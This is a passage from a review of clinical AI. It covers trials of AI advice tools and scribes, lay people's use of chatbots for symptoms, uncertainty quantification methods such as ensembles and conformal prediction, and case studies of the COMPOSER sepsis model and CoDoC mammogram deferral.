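The reviewers also examined 1,000 of the tool's most serious alerts and judged 4.2% of the outputs at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. The officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases and not at all in 23.2%, and the reviewers thought the officers' response was unjustified in 72% of cases. So language models have the same problem as risk models, in that busy clinicians often don't fully follow advice that requires them to do something different, even when the advice is mostly sound.

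One officer told Michigan Public (2026) that AI Consult helped her catch a baby's heart defect she would otherwise have missed. Such cases are too rare to measure in this trial. Agweyu and colleagues report that detecting a modest change in deaths and hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients. The tool costs $0.04 per patient, so even a small benefit could make it worthwhile.

### When patients ask the questions

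Bean and colleagues tested how people with no medical training use language models for medical decisions. They gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems, such as a sudden severe headache, and asked them what might be wrong and whether to stay at home, call an ambulance or do something in between. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and the rest used whatever they normally would, mostly internet searches.

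Given the full description, the models alone named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People using the models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and people without them had 1.76 times the odds of naming one. The models alone chose the right next step 56.3% of the time, while their users did so less than 44.2% of the time, about as often as people without the models.

The models mentioned a relevant condition in only about 69% of the conversations, partly because people left out symptoms. In 16 of 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the first message was incomplete. People then often failed to pick the right condition from the models' suggestions, only about a third of which were correct. The models were also inconsistent. Two people described symptoms of the same kind of brain bleed in similar words, but one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a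 dark room.

All three models date from 2024, and current ones are much stronger. However, greater medical knowledge can't help much with cases the old models already solved 95% of the time. A newer model would have to get better at asking questions and making its main point clear, and only a test with real people can show whether it has. When Bean and colleagues replaced the participants with simulated ones, the models did better, and the results barely predicted how real people would fare.

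### Testing after the fact

With generative tools, the validation gap mostly comes after deployment instead of before it. The gap has also narrowed for AI scribes. *Artificial Intelligence and Clinician Burnout in the United States* lists three randomised trials of scribes, while a typical published prediction model has about a 1% chance of getting any impact study within ten years. Three products account for more than 80% of scribe installations at Epic hospitals, so a few trials can cover most of the scribes doctors use.

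But these trials mainly measure doctors' time and exhaustion. If a scribe leaves out an allergy and the doctor doesn't notice, the harm may come months later, when someone else relies on the note. Evidence on AI medical advice is even weaker. Handler describes a review of more than 500 studies of medical AI, of which nearly half used exam-style questions and only 5% used real patient data.

Supporters of fast adoption argue that clinicians can see the tools' value for themselves, and an executive quoted by Bruce interprets Stanford's high uptake as a sign of this. They can also point out that trial results quickly go out of date. Agweyu and colleagues describe their result as a benchmark for one point in time, since newer models will probably do better. A hospital that monitors a scribe can switch it off if it causes problems, and doctors can return to typing their notes.

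In a report summarised in Handler's article, researchers at Stanford, Harvard and elsewhere argue that AI should meet the same standards of evidence as any other clinical intervention. The history of Epic's sepsis model supports this, because hospitals installed it when it was convenient and learned years later how poorly it worked. There are signs of the same pattern with generative AI. Everson and colleagues found that hospitals with robust local checks of their predictive AI were more likely to be planning to use generative AI than to be using it already, so the early adopters were not always the hospitals best prepared to find faults.

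Hospitals have a good case for adopting scribes with monitoring, provided that they compare samples of notes with recordings and use logs to measure time saved, rather than just asking doctors whether they like the product. The case is much weaker for chatbots that advise patients at home, because hospitals don't see those conversations and most patients don't seem to mention them to their doctors.

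## How can a model state how uncertain it is?

Suppose the kidney model gives each of two patients a 30% risk of injury. The first is a 70-year-old man with heart failure. The training records contain hundreds of men like him, about 30% of whom developed the injury. The second is a 24-year-old woman with a rare metabolic disease, and the records contain nobody like her. The model still returns 30% for her because its formula produces a number for any set of inputs.

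The pharmacist has much better reason to rely on the first figure than on the second, but the two look identical on the screen. Uncertainty quantification methods attach to each prediction a measure of how far to rely on it. Few medical models provide such a measure. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (Eniolade, 2026) cites a review in which fewer than 4% of machine learning studies in healthcare explicitly addressed uncertainty.

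### Chance and lack of knowledge

The man's uncertainty is mostly aleatoric, meaning it comes from chance in the outcome. Even the best possible model with these inputs couldn't identify which 30 of 100 such men will develop the injury. Much of the woman's uncertainty is epistemic, meaning it comes from a lack of knowledge. Her real risk might be 5% or 70%, and records of more patients like her would narrow that down. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, note that people long treated uncertainty as nearly the same as probability, and that safety-critical uses have made the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty more important.

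The boundary between reducible and irreducible uncertainty can move. If a new urine test could identify which of the men will develop the injury, some of what looked like chance would turn out to be missing information. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) points out that whether uncertainty is reducible depends heavily on what one counts as knowledge.

Good calibration doesn't separate the two kinds, because calibration is measured across groups of patients. Suppose the model gives a 30% risk to 1,000 patients, 20 of whom are as unusual as the woman, and 300 of the 1,000 develop the injury. The model is well calibrated at 30% even if the real risks of those 20 range from 5% to 70%.

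Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025), in *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, measured how unstable one patient's risk can be. They trained 59,400 models to estimate the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant, then applied all of them to the same 100 patients. When the models differed only in which 10,000 patients they were trained on, a patient's risk varied by 4 percentage points on average. When the models also differed in statistical method, in how the data defined things such as tumour size, and in the hospital that supplied the patients, it varied by 39 points. For one patient the range was 99 points. Yet the average AUC was above 0.9 throughout. (The large training sets were synthetic, generated from real patients.)

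A model can improve decisions across a whole population even when its risk estimates for individuals are uncertain, so Barreñada and colleagues don't conclude that such models are useless. But more data from the same source hardly reduced the 39 points. Most of the methods below vary only the training run or the sample, so they probably underestimate the uncertainty.

### Comparing many versions of a model

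A Bayesian model has a range of plausible values for each weight, some more probable than others, where an ordinary model has one fixed value. To make a prediction, it draws many sets of weights, calculates the risk with each, and reports the average and the spread. Every set of weights that fits the training records gives the man about the same risk. The records barely constrain the weights that matter for the woman, so her calculated risk differs from one set to the next.

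The exact calculation works well for a regression with ten predictors but is infeasible for a neural network with millions of weights. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* describes even the usual approximations as too computationally demanding for many clinical settings.

Monte Carlo dropout is an approximation that takes less computation. Dropout randomly switches off some of a network's units during training to discourage overfitting, and developers normally disable it afterwards. If they leave it on, they can run the same patient's data through the network 50 times and see how much the answers vary. This needs no extra training, but each prediction takes 50 runs, and the spread depends partly on how many units the developers choose to switch off. For images, they can instead run one network on slightly rotated, cropped or recoloured copies of the same image (test-time augmentation).

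A deep ensemble is a set of networks, often five, that developers train separately from different random starting points. An ensemble of five takes about five times as much computation to train and run as a single network. *Enhancing Multi-Label Thoracic Disease Diagnosis with Deep Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) calls deep ensembles the state of the art, particularly for data unlike the training set.

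Developers often use an ensemble to split uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic parts. The calculation uses entropy, which for a risk p is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). Entropy is 0 when the outcome is certain and 1 when the odds are even. The entropy of the five networks' average risk measures total uncertainty. The average of their individual entropies is the aleatoric part, and the remainder, which comes from disagreement between the networks, is the epistemic part.

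| | Risks from five networks | Average | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man | 28%, 29%, 30%, 31%, 32% | 30% | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.00 |
| Woman | 5%, 10%, 20%, 45%, 70% | 30% | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.21 |

In practice, aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty rarely separate cleanly. Wizgall, Tirpitz and Seiler (2026), in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, note that the field has no universally accepted definition of either. *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) tested two standard methods for separating them and found that neither succeeded. *Position* (2025) cites a test on ordinary photographs in which the two estimates were almost perfectly correlated, so they gave almost the same information. A large spread is still a useful warning, but a hospital shouldn't assume that the "epistemic"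 figure shows how much collecting more data would help.

A small spread between the predictions of several versions of a model can make those predictions seem more reliable than they are, because all the versions learn from the same records. If five networks have each learned to recognise one hospital's scanner instead of pneumonia, they can agree on the wrong diagnosis.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

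Another approach is to check whether the patient resembles the training data, regardless of the prediction. A detector might use the network's internal features to measure how far a new scan lies from the training scans, and flag the scan if the distance is too large. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) shows how to set the cut-off so that the detector flags no more than, say, 5% of familiar cases on average. There is no comparable guarantee for the share of unfamiliar cases it catches.

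*OpenMIBOOD* (2025) compared 24 methods for detecting inputs unlike a model's training data, using 14 datasets of tissue slides, endoscopy images and brain scans. Methods that did best on everyday photographs were often not the best for medical images. Using a network's own uncertainty to detect unfamiliar inputs is also risky because, according to *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026), common types of network can be overconfident on inputs far from anything in their training data.

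A detector that flags unfamiliar inputs can flag correct predictions and miss wrong ones. For example, a new scanner may change every image without affecting the diagnoses. If a hospital starts giving a drug that protects the kidneys, its patients' blood results will look the same as before, so the detector will not flag them even though the model now overestimates everyone's risk.

### Confidence measures for language models

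A chatbot that suggests a diagnosis in a sentence doesn't give a numerical risk that a hospital can check for calibration. Researchers can ask it to state its confidence as a percentage, or look up the probability it assigned to the words of its answer. They can also ask it the same question ten times and count how often the answer is the same, which takes ten times as much computation.

*Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* compared models' stated confidence with their word probabilities on 2,487 American medical exam questions. It used the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the confidence and the result (1 if right, 0 if wrong), so lower is better. Word probabilities scored better for every model, though only slightly for GPT-4o (0.09 against 0.10). Larger models were much better calibrated. The typical gap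 between confidence and accuracy was under 10 percentage points for GPT-4o and over 30 for GPT-3.5.

Repeating the question to measure a model's uncertainty fails when the model gives the same wrong answer every time. In *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning*, the best models tested, including o1 and DeepSeek-R1, were overconfident by this measure on problems they often got wrong.

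Newer models may well do better on exam questions, but those questions supply all the relevant facts. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) criticizes earlier benchmarks for measuring confidence only under these conditions. In a real consultation the facts emerge gradually, and in the British study of people consulting chatbots, many first messages left out important symptoms. A useful confidence measure would start low and rise as the patient supplied the missing facts. *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases* notes that there is still no standard method for measuring language models' confidence.

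### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a model's output into a set of answers that contains the right one at a chosen average rate. It works with any model and needs almost no extra computation.

Suppose an emergency department has a model that assigns a probability to each of four diagnoses for every breathless patient. The hospital wants sets of diagnoses that contain the true one 90% of the time.

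1. It takes 99 past patients who played no part in training and whose diagnoses doctors have confirmed.
2. It scores how badly the model fits each patient, as 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the true diagnosis. A patient with pneumonia to whom the model gave an 85% chance of pneumonia scores 0.15.
3. It sorts the 99 scores and takes the 90th smallest as the cut-off. Say this is 0.80.
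4. When a new patient arrives, it scores every possible diagnosis in the same way and keeps those that score 0.80 or less.

| Diagnosis | Model's probability | Score | In the set? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart failure | 55% | 0.45 | Yes |
| Pneumonia | 30% | 0.70 | Yes |
| Flare-up of chronic lung disease | 10% | 0.90 | No |
| Blood clot in the lung | 5% | 0.95 | No |

The doctor sees a set of two diagnoses, heart failure and pneumonia. A clearer case would give a set of one.

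This works because, if nothing distinguishes the new patient from the 99, she is equally likely to be in any of the 100 places when all are ranked by the score of their true diagnosis. She therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, and whenever she is, her score is within the cut-off and the set contains her diagnosis.

In general, with n held-out cases and an acceptable error rate α, the cut-off is the kth smallest score, where

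k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

and the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 cases and α = 0.1, k is 100 × 0.9 = 90. With 50 cases it is 45.9, which rounds up to 46. With eight cases it is 9, and since there is no ninth score, the set has to include every diagnosis.

The same method gives a range for a numerical prediction. If a model predicts a six-day hospital stay, and the 90th smallest of its errors on 99 past patients was three days, the range is three to nine days.

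The coverage guarantee holds even if the model is poor. Angelopoulos and Bates point out that a model with random scores would still reach 90% coverage, but its prediction sets would be too large to be useful. Coverage alone is therefore a poor test of quality. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* compared prediction sets with the diagnoses that several experts considered plausible, and found that the usual coverage checks overestimate how well the sets perform.

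The 90% is also an average over all the calibration samples the hospital might have drawn. If its 99 patients happen to be easy cases, the cut-off will be too low. With 99 cases, the hospital's actual coverage could easily be anywhere from 83% to 95%. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest using about 1,000 cases, which usually keeps coverage between 88% and 92%.

All of this depends on exchangeability, which means that if someone shuffled the new patient's record in with the 99 old ones, no systematic difference in the data would identify the new one. A hospital breaks this assumption if it calibrates during a winter flu epidemic and uses the sets in July, or if it borrows another hospital's cut-off.

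Conformal prediction is less useful for the kidney model, which predicts a yes-or-no outcome. The only possible sets are "injury", "no injury", both and neither, and a set containing both gives the pharmacist no basis for a decision. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker, 2025) shows that 90% coverage guarantees little when there are only two possible answers. Among 100 patients, a model could reach it by giving only the correct answer for 80, both answers for 10 and only the wrong answer for 10. It could also reach it by giving both answers for 90 and only the wrong answer for 10.

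The basic method wouldn't separate the man from the woman either. Its score depends only on the model's probability, which is 30% for both, so they get the same set. To separate them, a developer would have to add something else to the score, such as the disagreement between networks in an ensemble.

### Coverage for each group of patients

The coverage guarantee applies to patients on average. If coverage is 95% in a group that makes up 80% of patients and 70% in the other 20%, average coverage is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70% = 90%. The hospital has met its 90% target, but the error rate is six times as high in the smaller group (30% versus 5%).

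Mehrtens and colleagues found this kind of gap in a model for seven skin conditions. Its prediction sets met the coverage target overall, but they contained the right answer more often than the target required for harmless moles and less often for melanoma, the most dangerous condition.

*Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (You, Ou and colleagues, 2026) reports a more extreme case. The study predicted deaths among intensive care patients, calibrating at some American hospitals and testing at others. For one model, the prediction sets contained the true outcome for 89.5% of all patients, but for only 16.1% of those who died. Fewer than 11% of patients died, so the method could miss most of the deaths and still come close to 90% overall.

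The usual remedy is to calibrate a separate cut-off for each group. This restores the guarantee within each group, as long as new patients in the group resemble its calibration cases. When You and colleagues set separate cut-offs by outcome and predicted risk, coverage of deaths rose to 90.8%, but the prediction sets for 63.7% of patients contained both outcomes.

Small groups also need enough cases. If the smaller group supplies 20 of the 99 calibration patients, its cut-off is the 19th smallest of 20 scores, so one or two odd patients can shift it a long way. Dividing patients more finely makes this worse. Zhong, Tai and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Grouping Conformal Prediction for Effective Subgroup Reliability*, tested several methods on American hospital records, with groups defined by race, sex and insurance:

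| Calibration | Average distance of groups from the 90% target | Average number of answers in a set |
|---|---|---|
| One cut-off for everyone | 27 points | 1.2 |
| One characteristic at a time | 8 points | 1.3 |
| All characteristics jointly | 20 points | 2.8 |
| Zhong and colleagues' method | 1 point | 1.1 |

The proposed method learns which patients have similar errors and pools them, so it doesn't need data on race or insurance. Its advantage over the best competing method was small on the other three datasets.

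A patient would prefer a guarantee that applies to her in particular. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) explain in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* why no method can give one without further assumptions. Her exact combination of age, history and blood results may never have occurred in the data. Unless we assume that similar patients have similar outcomes, we cannot rule out that she is an exception, and the only safe prediction is a range too wide to be meaningful.

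A weaker guarantee has nearly the same problem. Suppose a hospital wants 95% coverage in every possible group that makes up at least 10% of its patients, without naming the groups in advance. Barber and colleagues prove that the hospital can do essentially no better than aim for 99.5% coverage overall, which makes the ranges very wide. Hospitals can get useful guarantees for a modest number of groups, but they have to decide beforehand which groups matter.

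### Withholding an answer

In selective prediction, the model answers only when its uncertainty is below a threshold, and a clinician handles the other cases. The idea goes back at least to a 1970 paper by Chow on pattern recognition, according to *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026).

Suppose a model is wrong about 100 of 1,000 scans. The hospital sends the 200 most uncertain scans to a radiologist, and 60 of the errors are among them. The model now classifies the other 800 scans with 40 errors, so its error rate falls from 10% to 5%. If the uncertainty measure were unrelated to the errors, the 200 scans would contain about 20 of them and the rate would stay at about 10%. Sending more scans to the radiologist reduces the model's errors further but gives the radiologist more work.

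*Beyond Accuracy* (Jebeli, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) compared uncertainty methods on 242,000 eye photographs covering three diseases. One measure was the share of photographs a model could answer with no more than 5% of its answers wrong. For glaucoma, a general-purpose network reached 44% using only its own confidence, 61% using altered copies of each image, and 18% using the disagreement within an ensemble. For age-related macular degeneration, altered copies raised the share from 5% to 57%. For diabetic eye disease, no method exceeded 6% with any of the three networks.

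The ensemble's disagreement ranked errors less well than plain confidence did in all nine combinations of disease and network. This is surprising given the method's good reputation, but the design may partly explain it. The five members shared one frozen network and differed only in a small final layer, so they were more alike than five separately trained networks. The shares are also somewhat optimistic, because the researchers read them off the test images, whereas a hospital would have to set its threshold beforehand on other images.

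Conformal prediction produces a set of possible diagnoses that includes the correct one in, for example, 90% of cases. Some developers let the model answer only when this set contains a single diagnosis. Mehrtens and colleagues consider this a mistake, because the 90% is an average over all sets and may not hold for those with a single diagnosis. Given enough labelled data, other methods can guarantee a maximum error rate for the cases the model answers.

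The benefits can also be uneven. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* warns that withholding answers based on confidence disproportionately affects small groups. *Data-Driven Priors for Uncertainty-Aware Risk Prediction of Clinical Deterioration using Multimodal Data* (2026) found that a model with better uncertainty estimates improved selective prediction in every age group, but the selective AUC rose from 0.63 to 0.86 for patients over 60 and only from 0.56 to 0.72 for those aged 18 to 45.

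### Does the stated uncertainty hold up at a new hospital?

Uncertainty warnings are most valuable when a model is used on patients it was not built for, but they are also least reliable then. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) tested Bayesian networks, dropout, ensembles and conformal methods on seven engineering datasets. Coverage was good on familiar data, fell slightly when the data changed a little and fell sharply when they changed a lot.

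Eniolade found a similar collapse in medicine. He trained five models to detect chronic kidney disease on 400 patients from a hospital in India, then tested them on 97 patients in Boston. Conformal coverage, with a target of 90%, fell from 80–98% to 21–25%. For one model, more than half of the sets were empty, meaning that neither answer fitted well enough, which was a visible sign of trouble. The regression model's sets showed no such sign, because each contained a single answer. That answer was correct for 24% of the Boston patients, exactly the share who had the disease, so the model had probably labelled everyone as ill. The test was harsh because seven of the 24 inputs were missing in Boston and Eniolade filled them in with typical values from India.

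Milder changes do less damage. In the study by You and colleagues, average coverage stayed near 90% at hospitals that had supplied no calibration data, but low coverage at one hospital can cancel out high coverage at another in that average. Their method calibrates separately according to whether staff had recorded a certain measurement. It narrowed the gaps between groups when they pooled all the hospitals, but most of that improvement disappeared within individual hospitals.

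Other kinds of uncertainty estimate give mixed results. *Uncertainty-Aware Longitudinal Forecasting of Alzheimer's Disease Progression Using Deep Learning* (2026) reports that, among patients from an outside study, predictions with higher epistemic uncertainty tended to have larger errors, as a clinician would want. In *Reliable machine learning models in genomic medicine using conformal prediction*, a lymphoma model misclassified 129 of 789 outside samples, and the conformal version flagged 112 of those errors as uncertain. The value of those flags also depends on how many correct classifications the conformal version flagged.

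By contrast, *Multimodal Deep Learning for Uncertainty-Aware Radiation Pneumonitis Risk Prediction* (2026) found that uncertainty hardly changed when a model of lung damage from radiotherapy was tested on an outside group of patients, and treated this as evidence that the model generalises. This is reasonable because the model still ranked patients well. Similarly stable uncertainty would be alarming if a model's accuracy had dropped, so a hospital can't interpret it without also checking accuracy.

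The most dependable way to restore conformal prediction's coverage at a new site is to recalibrate on local patients. Mehrtens and colleagues lost coverage when they applied a cancer detector to tissue slides from other hospitals, and restored it by recalibrating on 1,000 local images. *High performance white blood cell classification using ensemble CNNs* reported 90.2% coverage on an outside dataset after local recalibration. *Evaluating Conformal Reliability of Pathway-Level Transcriptomic Signatures Under Cross-Cohort Shift* (2026) found that coverage for models predicting death from sepsis varied widely across four outside patient groups, but came close to the target after calibration on each group's own outcomes.

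If only the mix of patients has changed, a hospital may be able to recalibrate a model without collecting new diagnoses. Angelopoulos and Bates describe a model that predicts diseases from MRI scans and was calibrated on equal numbers of infants and adults, but is used where 95% of patients are adults. Giving the adult calibration cases more weight corrects the cut-off, provided a given scan still implies the same diagnosis.

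Otherwise the hospital has to collect confirmed diagnoses, and 1,000 of them could take a small hospital years. Mehrtens and colleagues also ask whether a hospital with that much labelled data should use it to improve the model instead.

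## Does stating uncertainty make clinical AI safer, more trusted or more used?

Collecting a thousand confirmed diagnoses to calibrate an uncertainty estimate is worthwhile only if the estimate improves something. Advocates expect uncertainty estimates to reduce errors, help clinicians judge when to trust a model, and get more models used. Some evidence suggests they can reduce errors, but there is very little on how clinicians respond to them, and nobody seems to have measured their effect on adoption.

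### The proposal

*Second opinion needed* (Kompa, Snoek and Beam, 2021) points out that a doctor with a puzzling patient asks a colleague, and calls for an equivalent in software. When a prediction is too uncertain, the model would return "I don't know" and a person would look at the case. The pharmacist could still see the kidney model's risk estimate, but a flag would warn her to investigate before relying on it, perhaps with another blood test.

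Proponents of uncertainty estimates expect them to flag patients unlike those in the training data, such as someone whose organs are mirrored left to right. They also expect the estimated uncertainty to rise when a hospital's patients differ from those the model was built on. Doctors would gradually learn when to accept a prediction, and their trust would grow.

In *Clinical AI tools must convey predictive uncertainty for each individual patient*, Banerji, Chakraborti and colleagues (2023) say they think AI is rare in clinics partly because developers aim for accuracy across a population, while a patient wants to know how sure the doctor is about her. With conformal prediction, the doctor would see a short list of possible diagnoses when the model is reliable and a long one when it isn't. They say this "circumvents many of the practical hindrances to deployment of AI into the clinic".

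They also describe conformal prediction as a rigorous assessment of uncertainty for each individual. This overstates the method, because its guarantee holds only on average across patients.

### A sepsis model that withholds its score

*Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) describes COMPOSER, a neural network that predicts sepsis from hospital records. To screen out unfamiliar cases, COMPOSER compares the patient's record every hour with two stored sets of examples, one from patients with sepsis and one from patients without. If the record is more unusual than at least 95% of the examples in both sets, COMPOSER labels the case "indeterminate" and gives no risk score.

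The researchers tested the sepsis model on 515,720 patients from UC San Diego, where they built it, and Emory University Hospital. The model withheld a prediction for about 20% of the hourly records without sepsis and 8% of those with it. For only about 1% of patients with sepsis did it withhold a prediction throughout the hours when a warning would have counted.

In Emory's intensive care units, COMPOSER gave 85% fewer false alarms than a plain neural network with the same inputs. But the plain network also lacked COMPOSER's method of giving less weight to old measurements, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of withholding predictions. The figures are also hard to reconcile, because the two models had almost the same positive predictive value (24.3% and 23.0%), which would mean COMPOSER had lost most of the true alarms along with the false ones. The researchers may have counted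 alarms in more than one way.

In San Diego's emergency departments, COMPOSER had a higher AUC than Epic's sepsis model (0.94 against 0.88), but its false alarm rate was only slightly lower (0.047 per patient-hour against 0.050).

The hospital turned on COMPOSER in two emergency departments in December 2022. If a patient's score passed the threshold, the nurse who opened the chart saw an alert with the main reasons for it. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) compared 5,065 patients with sepsis in the 705 days before the launch with 1,152 in the 145 days after it.

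| | Before | Expected afterwards without COMPOSER | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Died in hospital | 10.3% | 11.4% | 9.5% |
| Received the full set of recommended early care | 48.3% | 48.4% | 53.4% |

There were 22 fewer deaths than expected, but more than half of that difference comes from a statistical forecast that deaths would otherwise have risen. The plausible range for the expected rate was 9.8% to 13.0%. The fall was significant at only one of the two sites, and both sites used the model during those months, so there was no comparison group from the same period. The hospital had also spent about six months preparing, including surveying and teaching the nurses.

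Even if COMPOSER saved lives, this study can't show that withholding uncertain predictions helped, because every patient after the launch was exposed to the whole package. Boussina and colleagues cite a randomised trial of 142 patients in which another machine learning alert reduced deaths. According to Shashikumar and colleagues, no earlier sepsis model could detect unfamiliar patients, so the alert in that trial worked without this feature. To measure the feature's effect, a hospital would have to run COMPOSER with it switched on in some randomly chosen wards and off in others.

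The nurses kept responding to the alerts, closing only about 6% without choosing a response. Each nurse received an average of 1.65 alerts per month. If withholding uncertain predictions helped keep that number low, it may also have helped keep the nurses responding.

### Passing the scan to a radiologist

CoDoC, a system from Google, decides whether to accept an AI product's reading of a scan or leave the scan to radiologists. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues designed it for products that a hospital can't modify (*Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral*, 2022). CoDoC uses the product's confidence scores, the radiologists' readings and the correct answers from a set of past cases to estimate the scores at which radiologists are more likely than the product to be right. It then leaves new scans with those scores to the radiologists.

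The researchers tested CoDoC on past mammograms from 25,856 British women. It found about as many cancers as the usual double reading, while the number of women recalled for further tests fell from 48 to 41 per 1,000. Radiologists would have made 0.7 readings per case instead of 2.1. Google DeepMind (2023) announced a 25% reduction in false positives, but the specificities in the preprint (96.1% for double reading and 96.9% for CoDoC) imply about 20%.

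CoDoC was less consistent on chest X-rays from tuberculosis screening in Bangladesh. It raised the specificity of three commercial products by 1.7 to 5.0 percentage points but didn't help the two most accurate ones. Even when the researchers gave the method the test answers in advance, to find the best result any rule based on confidence scores could achieve, those two gained almost nothing. Deferring to a clinician helps only if the clinician tends to be right in the cases where the software is unsure.

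CoDoC's results come from simulations using readings that radiologists had already made in normal work. Radiologists who knew that the software had kept the easy cases might read the rest more cautiously and recall more women. Dvijotham and colleagues say prospective studies are needed. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* reports that a similar system for liver scarring reduced the need for radiologists' assessments by 74% to 92%.

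### What clinicians do with the information

CoDoC acts on a confidence score by itself, but many advocates also want clinicians to see how uncertain a prediction is. A radiologist interviewed for *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* complained that the software "will never say that it doesn't know". Patient groups consulted for *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models* generally wanted to be told how uncertain the predictions about them were.

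Very few experiments have tested how clinicians use an AI's stated uncertainty. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review, found only two studies that tested the effect of showing the AI's level of certainty. In one, participants diagnosed more accurately overall when they could see it, but clinicians did worse when the displayed certainty was high, possibly because of automation bias. In the other, explanations of low-certainty advice helped experts but not non-experts. Shashikumar and colleagues cite a more encouraging experiment, in which telling users that a case was an outlier helped them spot and correct a model's mistakes.

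*Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026) showed five medical experts a model's classifications of blood cells along with uncertainty scores. When the model was wrong, the experts agreed with it in 12 of 30 responses. In half of these 30 responses, the uncertainty score was low, so the experts had no warning. The study tested whether explaining the scores helped, and it can't show whether having the scores was better than having none.

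Clinicians may also ignore or misread uncertainty information. *Responsible Integration of AI in Cancer Genomics* (2026) warns that they may ignore it when it is too complex or fits poorly into their work, and treat the model's output as simply right or wrong. According to *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI*, most systems combine uncertainty from chance and from lack of knowledge in one score, so a doctor may think a patient's condition is complex when in fact the model has seen too few similar patients.

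Software could suggest an action instead of showing a number. *CURE-AI*, a design framework, proposes that software work out what the uncertainty means for the patient and recommend a response, such as obtaining missing data or asking a clinician to decide. A pharmacist could do more with "repeat the creatinine test" than with a risk of "30%, plus or minus 25". This seems sensible, but the framework is conceptual and doesn't show that clinicians would make better decisions.

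*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) points out that there is also no well-defined best way for a person to use a prediction set. The emergency doctor in the earlier example saw a set containing heart failure and pneumonia, but not the model's probabilities for them, 55% and 30%. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* found that sets often included unlikely diagnoses along with the correct one.

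Banerji and colleagues argue that a long list of possible diagnoses is a sign that the doctor should gather more information, though critics can fairly call such a list useless. *Toward uncertainty-aware clinical decision support for treatment response prediction in metastatic NSCLC*, a study of lung cancer, recommends closer monitoring or more tests, but not a change in treatment, when the model's prediction set contains both "will respond" and "won't respond". This is useful when the decision can wait, but less so in an emergency, because doctors treating someone who can't breathe probably already know that they need more information.

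### Who checks the patients without a prediction?

Suppose the kidney model withholds its risk estimate for 200 of 1,000 patients, and these patients are otherwise like the rest. Alerts fall from 170 to 136. If the pharmacist also checks all 200 patients without an estimate, she has 336 checks. At 15 minutes each, they take 84 hours instead of 42.5. If nobody checks those 200 patients, the hospital misses 16 injuries that the model would have flagged.

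A good uncertainty measure would do better than this, because it would mostly withhold wrong predictions. But staff still need to know what to do about patients whose predictions are withheld. Shashikumar and colleagues admit that it isn't obvious how to treat an indeterminate patient differently from a low-risk one. They suggest sorting indeterminate patients by the cause of the uncertainty and, for example, ordering more laboratory tests for some of them. *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* describes a later system that uses a language model for patients whose COMPOSER scores fall in an uncertain range. The model checks for 19 possible conditions, including severe sepsis and illnesses that resemble it.

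The extra work from withheld predictions is a bigger problem for alerts than for screening. CoDoC could save radiologists time because they would otherwise read every mammogram. On a ward where nobody checks every patient's medicines, each withheld prediction either creates a new task or leaves a patient unchecked.

A model may also withhold predictions mostly from groups that are scarce in the training data, but this isn't always bad for them. CoDoC passed mammograms from women over 70 to radiologists more often, although it didn't know the women's ages. These women were better off because the AI product had a much lower specificity than the radiologists in this group. They might have been worse off if deferral had meant joining a long queue.

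Uncertainty estimates can also help reveal unequal performance. *Conformal uncertainty quantification to evaluate predictive fairness of foundation AI model* uses prediction sets to check whether a skin lesion model works equally well across groups, since white patients make up most of the available data. Such checks require researchers to break down their results by group, but the survey *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2025) found that few do.

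### Warnings that need validation too

A more basic objection is that uncertainty estimates can fail at a new hospital, as they did when Eniolade took kidney disease models from India to Boston. Kompa and colleagues acknowledge that conformal prediction isn't generally robust to dataset shift, although researchers have extended it to handle some kinds of shift.

COMPOSER's AUC at Emory was 0.925 in intensive care and 0.938 in the emergency department, not far below its results in San Diego. However, it flagged 71% of the emergency department's hourly records with sepsis, compared with 78% to 80% in San Diego. It may therefore have recognised many unfamiliar patients, but the hospital would still have needed to check the threshold.

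Developers don't always test their uncertainty estimates on patients from other institutions. *An evaluation of uncertainty quantification methods and measures* compared several methods for predicting the outcome of radiotherapy, but only on patients from one institution. An uncertainty estimate needs external validation as much as the prediction does. Adding one therefore gives developers more to validate, and most have not yet externally validated their predictions.

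### What regulators ask for

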